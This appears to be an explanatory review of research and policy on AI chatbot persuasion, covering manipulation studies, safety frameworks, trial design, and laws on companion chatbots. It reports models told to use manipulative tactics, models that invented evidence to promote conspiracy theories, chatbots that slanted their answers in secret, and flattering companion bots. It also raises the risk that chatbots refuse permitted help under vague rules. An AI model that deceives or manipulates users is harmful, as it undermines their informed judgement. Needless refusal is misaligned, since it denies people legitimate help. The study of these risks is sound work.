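| Skilled human comparators | Calling an AI superhuman because it beat amateurs |
| Results for the most affected people | Missing serious harm to a few people behind a small average |

These mistakes are easy to make. For example, if researchers had surveyed voters only a few days after the Obama campaign's calls, they would not have learned that the effect faded.

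The effect on the most affected people is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how a person would have answered without the conversation. Someone who moves 40 points may have misread the question the first time. Researchers can instead compare how often large shifts follow a persuasive chat and a placebo chat. Suppose 6% of people move at least 40 points towards the chatbot's position after the persuasive chat, and 2% do after the placebo. Persuasion then accounts for about four large shifts per hundred people, and an experiment with about 400 people per group would probably detect that effect. If persuasion causes only one large shift per 200 people, the experiment would need nearly 14,000 people per group.

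The requirements also conflict. Researchers who let people ignore the chatbot learn how many would use it, but have fewer conversations from which to measure its effect. A sensible compromise would be to give every new model a quick test, with a placebo conversation and a real petition, and to run a long trial every year or so to learn how the quick test's scores relate to persuasion in ordinary life.

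### Seven models and a campaign advertisement

Chen and colleagues' two experiments were about setting the federal minimum wage at $15 an hour and charging unauthorised immigrants the lower, in-state college fees. In a typical conversation, the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot wrote 600 to 800.

In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case. They raised opposition to the higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The 5.9 is less certain because a technical fault left that video blank, so the researchers took the figure from an earlier study and reweighted it to match the new participants.

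In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives the effects in percentage points for two sets of instructions.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

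Claude came first overall, but GPT-5 had the largest effect under the plain instructions and the smallest when told to use information. The standard errors are two to five points, so the exact order is uncertain. However, the older GPT-4.1's effect fell similarly in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7, with standard errors of about one point. Evaluators should therefore try several sets of instructions, because using just one could badly underestimate a model.

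These results also weaken the case that chatbots persuade through facts. The information instructions had no overall advantage, and conversations with more sources and numbers weren't followed by larger changes of opinion. Newer models may already supply enough facts when told only to persuade. Suggestions to take action, such as calling a state representative, were most strongly associated with changed opinions. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has already started to agree.

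In the second experiment, a model refused in only one conversation, where Claude presented both sides instead of arguing for one. A campaign that wanted these models to argue for its policy would therefore have met almost no refusals.

The experiments are useful for ranking models and comparing a chat with an advertisement, but they can't show how chatbots compare with a skilled person in conversation. The control groups watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, which required much less attention than a chat. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

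### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the chatbot. The researchers instructed one version of it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. They gave another version a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

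In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's policy views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other people was associated with more. In the supplement conversations, however, the version told to manipulate got more people to switch their preference. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, but it evidently can't replace testing whether people change their minds.

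The study's control group is a bigger problem. It read one-sided cards, which were unusually persuasive for supplements, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a post about the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health. That may be partly because the cards it was compared with were more persuasive on that topic. A neutral placebo conversation would have made the three topics easier to compare.

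The measure of belief change is also crude because it counts people who switch sides. On a 0 to 100 scale, it includes someone who moves from 45 to 55 but not someone who moves from 5 to 45. Counting people rather than averaging their changes is useful, but it shows little about who moved furthest.

Participants could also say they would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus, which is better than asking only for opinions. However, the petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so people the chatbot won over saw a petition for its side instead of the opposing one. The chatbot could therefore gain signatures for its side without making anyone more willing to sign a petition.

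The comparison between countries is the study's most useful addition to the seven requirements. India differed significantly from the two Western countries in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. Campaign visits also had different effects in France and the United States, so a company that sells a chatbot worldwide shouldn't rely on tests in one or two countries.

The table applies the requirements to both studies and to Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers.

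| Requirement | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Akbulut and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo conversation | No | No | Yes |
| Separate survey | No | No | No |
| Follow-up after months | No | No | Yes |
| Real actions | No | Partly | Yes, small donations |
| Realistic uptake | No | No | No |
| Skilled human comparators | Partly, advertisements | No | Yes |
| Most affected people | No | Partly | Partly |

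### What companies and regulators ask for

OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as one of the main dangers it tracks. Its policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release once included a threshold for content that could make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. The second version of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas of capability and leaves persuasion out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's reason, that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and finds it unconvincing. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

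OpenAI has a reasonable case about severity, because no experiment has shown anything close to an ability to persuade almost anyone of anything. But removing the persuasion category also removed a reason to keep checking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. Both events that prompted the rewrite involved hacking, so there is no particular reason to expect the persuasion category to return. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*.

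By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a danger level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current version of its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the level but calls it "exploratory". A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google would then have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. The framework recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other dangers and society can defend itself.

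The framework sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". It also lets Google consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker protections. That makes sense for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, none would have to act first. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is favourable overall to the latest update but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

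Companies have also begun to mention manipulation in the model cards and similar documents they publish with new models. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro included early results from Akbulut and colleagues' method, and Google has released the materials so others can run the same experiments.

Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. But researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model is capable of it, so they have to measure small effects and estimate the harm from those. To do that, they need to know how many people would have such conversations, how long the effects last and who is affected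 most. Companies could report these things in a standard format so that outsiders could check the estimate and compare models.

### A year-long trial

A feasible trial would recruit people who already use a chatbot regularly and randomly assign them to three groups for six months. The control group would use an ordinary chatbot. The stealth group would use one that slants its answers whenever a particular policy comes up, as in Kalla's eight-week experiment. The open group would use the ordinary chatbot but be invited each month to a conversation that tries to change their mind about the policy. The control and stealth groups would also get monthly invitations, but to conversations about an unrelated topic.

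Participants would be free to decline, and the researchers would pay them only for answering surveys. The invitation shouldn't name the topic, or different kinds of people would accept in each group. Half of those who accept in the open group would talk to a trained canvasser instead of the AI. A different university would survey everyone at the start, after six months and after a year, and everyone could sign a real petition on either side. The analysis would compare the average effects, the number of large shifts, and the results for people with few close friends.

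The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If opinion is evenly split and roughly bell-shaped, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves about 1.2% of people across the middle, or 12,000 in every million. That could matter in a close vote, if the opinions lasted and determined how people voted. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{0.03^2} \approx 17{,}800 \text{ people.}$$

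The starting survey reduces this number, because much of the variation in final answers comes from differences that existed beforehand. If the correlation between people's first and last answers is 0.8, the requirement falls to

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times (1 - 0.8^2)}{0.03^2} = 6{,}400.$$

If 40% of participants drop out, the researchers must recruit about 10,700 per group, or 32,000 altogether. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people. By the same formula, fewer than 50 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.36, the effect of a single open conversation in Kalla's experiment. Small studies can therefore easily show that open persuasion works, but they can't rule out a small effect of hidden persuasion.

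The comparison with canvassers would be less precise. If a tenth of the open group accept an invitation, about 320 of the people who finish the trial will have talked to the AI and another 320 to a canvasser. That is enough to detect a difference as small as about 0.13 standard deviations.

Surveying the participants at $15 each would cost about $480,000, plus the canvassers' wages and the cost of the chatbot. That is expensive for a university but affordable for a large AI company, which also has the users. Outside researchers should control the random assignment and the data, since the company would have an interest in a reassuring result.

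### Persuading people without telling them

Hidden persuasion is hard to study without deceiving participants, because people who know what the chatbot is trying to do may react differently. Akbulut and colleagues told some participants they were testing a new investment or health platform, and told others that the study was partnered with local charities. The researchers had invented the platforms and charities, and they prevented participants in the charity version from leaving the browser window to look the charities up. Afterwards, all participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had really happened, then had to pass a quiz on it. A Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the research.

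Deceiving participants seems acceptable when the deception lasts less than an hour and the stakes are a few pounds, but it would be much harder to justify for a year. Explaining the deception after six months would spoil the final survey, but if researchers wait until the end, people may vote or quarrel with relatives because of the AI's slanted answers.

An explanation may not undo the persuasion either, because a participant can learn why a chatbot gave her an argument and still find it convincing. Researchers could check by surveying participants again a few weeks after the explanation, and could also send them the best opposing arguments, but neither step would repair the process harm.

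For a long trial, it would be better to ask for consent at the beginning. Researchers could tell participants that the chatbot may sometimes try to change their opinion on a public issue, and that they will learn which issue at the end. Anyone who disliked the idea could refuse. The warning would probably make people more suspicious and the measured effect somewhat smaller than in real life, but comparing the three groups would still be fair because all of them would get the same warning.

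The chatbot should make only true claims and avoid health, personal finances and any issue about to go to a vote. It should argue for the policy with half the participants and against it with the other half, so that the trial doesn't push public opinion in one direction. Someone outside the research team should be able to stop the trial for any participant who seems distressed or whose views change drastically.

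Even with these limits, it would be wrong to test hidden persuasion on people who are delusional or heavily dependent on a companion chatbot, who may also be the people it affects most. King says Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically on deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible. For the most vulnerable users, researchers could instead study conversations that have already happened, as *DelusionEval* did.

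## What could limit AI persuasion

A rule against AI persuasion will help only if it weakens something that makes chatbots persuasive. The experiments so far suggest two such things: the large number of claims a chatbot can make and people's trust that it isn't taking sides. Lawmakers have focused instead on users' attachment to chatbots and on chatbots' hidden purposes. There is less evidence that these increase persuasion, but they could do more harm to an individual.

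### Making chatbots stick to the truth

An accuracy rule should matter most when a chatbot is arguing for something false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. When the researchers let the chatbots lie, most of the chatbots promoted the theories about as well as they debunked them.

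In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It remained just as good at debunking, but when it argued for a theory, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which it didn't do as instructed. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Without those conversations, the average rise would have been

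$$\frac{4.55 + 0.148 \times 14.4}{0.852} \approx 7.8 \text{ points.}$$

The instruction therefore also made the chatbot less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. Its effect in those conversations was 64% as large as it was without the instruction.

The rest of the effect is harder to remove, because true statements can mislead. A chatbot could say that the American flag seems to ripple in film of the moon landing, and leave out that the astronauts were twisting the pole. Checking each claim separately wouldn't catch this. Belief rose by about five points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory.

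The fourth experiment tested whether newer models would hold back without an accuracy instruction. The researchers told each model to promote a theory and gave it permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
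| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | -14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so a company can build this restraint into a capable model, though the other three companies hadn't done so. Among the models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and was at least as persuasive as the others, which fits the earlier finding that falsehoods don't make chatbots more persuasive.

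Requiring chatbots to be accurate would do little about ordinary political persuasion. Most of the claims they make about British policies are already accurate, and there are usually enough true arguments to make a case for or against a tax. The rule would limit which beliefs a chatbot can spread more than how much it can change people's views on questions with no settled answer.

Corrections can repair some of the damage. People who read a correction of the chatbot's false claims straight after the conversation ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew which claims each person had heard. Journalists don't have that information about private chats, so they can't correct a chatbot's false claims the way they can correct a false advertisement that everyone can see.

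A legal accuracy requirement is difficult mainly because somebody has to decide what is accurate. That's easy for the date of an election and hard for the effect of immigration on wages. In the United States, such a rule would also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law against false statements in political campaigns in 2016. Companies can avoid the constitutional problem by choosing to instruct their models to be accurate, but then the public depends on them to keep that instruction.

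### Shorter and slower replies

Capping the length and speed of an AI's responses would directly reduce the number of claims it makes. When the AI was slowed down, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that a cap would reduce persuasion, but it doesn't show whether a cap would be worth having.

A cap weakens true arguments as much as false ones, whereas the accuracy instruction did not weaken debunking. A cap would also inconvenience ordinary users, such as someone comparing two pension plans who wants a full answer at once. A regulator could apply it only to chatbots instructed to persuade, but an operator who has hidden such instructions won't declare them. Campaigns could also get around a limit on each reply by sending more replies. AI companies would have reason to oppose a cap, and their users would probably agree.

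### Warning people about bias

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether a warning could make people less persuadable. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans had a short conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot had instructions to change their minds without deceiving them.

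Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also read about the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Democrats saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

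Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had seen the blank screen, and by 0.86 points among those who had read the stronger partisan warning, a 28% smaller effect (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The stronger warning also lowered the share of people who gave up the belief completely from 34% to 22%. The weaker partisan warning reduced the chatbot's effect nearly as much, but the general caution made no detectable difference. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more.

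If the economists are right, the warning in this experiment did harm, because it made people harder to correct. It also worked on supporters of both parties, although the researchers told them opposite things about the same chatbot. A politician could therefore use such a warning to protect supporters from accurate information, and DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has frequently called AI "woke". Even the stronger warning left more than two-thirds of the chatbot's effect in place.

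### Labelling AI as AI

A label identifying the writer as an AI seems to do much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages about public policies moved readers by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI or a human had written the message made no significant difference, although about 95% of them believed the label. Knowing that the writer is an AI also seems to matter little in conversations. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which a chatbot reduced false beliefs whether people thought it was human or knew it was an AI.

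Other results are less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can judge an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two findings.

The partisan warnings probably worked better than the AI labels because they told people which side the chatbot might be on. A notice naming the organisation behind a chatbot and its goal might also reduce persuasion more than a label would, without encouraging people to distrust chatbots that have no such goal. None of these experiments tested such a notice. It would cost very little, and a campaign that already puts its name on its texts would find it hard to object. AI companies have more reason to dislike partisan warnings, which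 also slightly lowered trust in chatbots generally.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California were already regulating companion chatbots in 2025, and both states went much further in 2026. New York's first law requires a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). California's first law, SB 243, required a similar reminder for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. A second California law, SB 1119, replaces those rules for minors with stricter ones (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

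| Law | Takes effect | Who gets most of the protection | Rules that could limit attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | November 2025 | All users | Reminders that the chatbot isn't human |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Minors | Reminders and suggested breaks |
| California's SB 1119 | January 2027, with most duties from July | Minors | Time limits, with memory and notifications off by default |
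| New York's second law | January 2027 | Minors | A ban on a dozen "unsafe" features |

A New York law bans chatbot features that include pretending to be a friend, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). California's SB 1119 makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent certain replies to children. These include excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that encourages children to rely on the chatbot or withdraw from friends and family, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

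Little evidence supports the reminders and time limits. In the four-week British trial, people became attached to a chatbot they talked to for only five to ten minutes each weekday, so a three-hour reminder would never have appeared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June draft that would have limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Those limits wouldn't have shortened any of the trial's sessions either. Time limits may still help people who talk to a chatbot all evening, but that needs testing.

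The case for limiting memory isn't much better, since adding memory had little effect on attachment in the same trial. But a chatbot without memory can't track which arguments worked on someone last week, so the limit might do more to prevent repeated persuasion than to prevent attachment.

Rules about how a chatbot behaves have better support from the randomised trials of friendly and flattering chatbots. New York's ban on chatbots pretending to be a friend and California's rule on flattery target that behaviour directly. But those trials studied adults, and the new laws protect children. Adults in both states get little more than a notice that the chatbot is a machine, which most of them already know. A political campaign or religious movement could still use chatbots to befriend lonely adults.

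Existing law may offer adults some protection. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

### Age checks and opposition

Protecting children takes some privacy away from everyone. Under SB 1119, companies must either find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Phones will send the user's age bracket to the app, but this may not work in a web browser. In such cases, California's proposed regulations would let companies estimate the user's age from their face or check their government identification. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's second law requires companies to offer a method that doesn't need government identification and to delete the age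 data afterwards.

Business groups opposed both 2026 laws. In California, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the June draft overly prescriptive and burdensome. The Business Council of New York State argued that its state's bill defined chatbots so broadly that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. Some children's groups also objected to California's bill and asked the state to make it stronger.

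OpenAI supported SB 1119, although its lobbyists had opposed a similar California bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI welcomed the bill's protection of "responsible uses of memory". Shortly before passing the bill, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman tried to lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that it's unclear whether Altman had anything to do with that change.

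### Bans on hidden manipulation

The broadest ban on manipulation is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

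The ban probably covers a companion app that pretends to love a lonely man and talks him into handing over his savings. Kalla's stealth chatbot was also deceptive, but it would be hard to call a one-point change of opinion significant harm. A lawyer might argue that changing an election's result harms a whole population, but would then have to prove that the chatbot had changed it.

The Act deals with elections mainly by classing AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight but doesn't prohibit the systems. This approach seems a better fit for political chatbots, since the duties don't depend on proving harm to a particular person.

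There is no good evidence yet on whether the ban prevents much manipulation. Hidden persuasion is hard to detect because each user sees only their own conversations. Even a dashboard that tracks chatbots' answers, such as the LLM Election Observatory, could miss a slant that appears only for certain users. The ban's wording is also vague, so a company that isn't sure where persuasion ends and manipulation begins might make its chatbot refuse to help someone stay motivated to stop drinking.

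DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a US plan to require companies that sell AI to the federal government to measure the AI's political bias. These measurements could reveal a hidden slant, but the plan would give the government a say in what counts as neutral.

Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale. Campaigns can still use bots if they disclose them. The experiments on labels suggest that disclosure won't make a bot's arguments much less convincing, though it could put some voters off replying.

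### A few days to reconsider

Door-to-door selling raised some of the same worries as AI persuasion. Customers at home can't walk away as they could in a shop, and may buy something just to get the salesperson to leave. The US Federal Trade Commission has let buyers cancel many such purchases since the 1970s. For a sale of $25 or more in the buyer's home, they have until midnight on the third business day. In the EU, buyers usually have 14 days. These cooling-off rules rely on the pressure wearing off rather than on restricting what the salesperson can say.

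A chatbot's influence wears off too, so the same idea could work for actions that can wait. If someone agreed in a chat to sign a petition or give money, the organisation could email them three days later and count the signature or take the payment only if they confirmed. This would stop more unwanted donations than a right to cancel, because people who had lost interest wouldn't have to do anything. It would also stop many donations that people still wanted to make but forgot to confirm. If half the donors never opened the email, a charity could lose half the money it raised this way, so charities would have good reason to object.

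Three days might also be too short. Researchers have measured how much persuasion remains after weeks or months, but not how much disappears in the first few days. They could easily measure this by randomising when people get the email.

Voters have no equivalent right to cancel a vote the following week. Some countries, including France, ban campaigning immediately before polling day. But these effects take weeks to fade, so a day of quiet is short by comparison, and it does nothing for people who have already voted by post. The ban also doesn't stop voters from asking a general-purpose chatbot about the candidates on election morning.

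### What restrictions could prevent

Many of these limits would also weaken chatbots that tell people true and useful things. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers who first used chatbots to reduce belief in conspiracy theories suggested adding such chatbots to search engines, so that people who search for a theory would also find accurate information about it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since extended this use of chatbots to theories about unfolding events, when false stories may spread before fact-checkers catch up.

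This use could have benefits beyond the people in the conversation. In the fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants drafted social media posts before and after the chat. Debunking lowered the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22. Promoting the theories had much less effect on what people would share. The posts were only drafts, but the result suggests that public discussion might become more accurate if chatbots argued on both sides. A cap on speed or a blanket ban on persuasion would also prevent this possible benefit.

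Badly drafted rules would also harm health counselling. A chatbot that helps a smoker quit needs to encourage her, and it should remember that she relapsed last week. The benefit is less certain here because motivational interviewing has had weak results for smokers. Still, an adult who asks for help changing a habit has chosen the goal herself, so there is little reason to restrict persuasion that she requested.

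Small campaigns have a weaker case against a ban on chatbots. A candidate without money or volunteers can use a chatbot to answer thousands of voters. But a rich opponent can buy the same software and a longer list of phone numbers, so cheap chatbots won't necessarily make elections more equal. A ban would still favour campaigns that can afford canvassers.

Restrictions can also protect established companies. The American Innovators Network, a trade group, argued that SB 1119 would cost startups disproportionately. A risk assessment and an annual audit cost about as much for a chatbot with 10,000 users as for one with millions, and OpenAI can easily afford both. This may be one reason OpenAI supported the law, though the lawsuits it faced over harm to children gave it other reasons.

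Rules about political speech could also entrench incumbents. Challengers depend more on persuasion because voters know less about them, while incumbents write the rules and often appoint the officials who enforce them. An official who judges accuracy could rule a challenger's criticism of the government false, and an appeal might not succeed until after the election. This is a serious argument against letting a government enforce accuracy or neutrality in political conversations. It is a much weaker argument against requiring every campaign and company to disclose who is behind a chatbot and what it is instructed to achieve, because an official can check that without deciding who is right.
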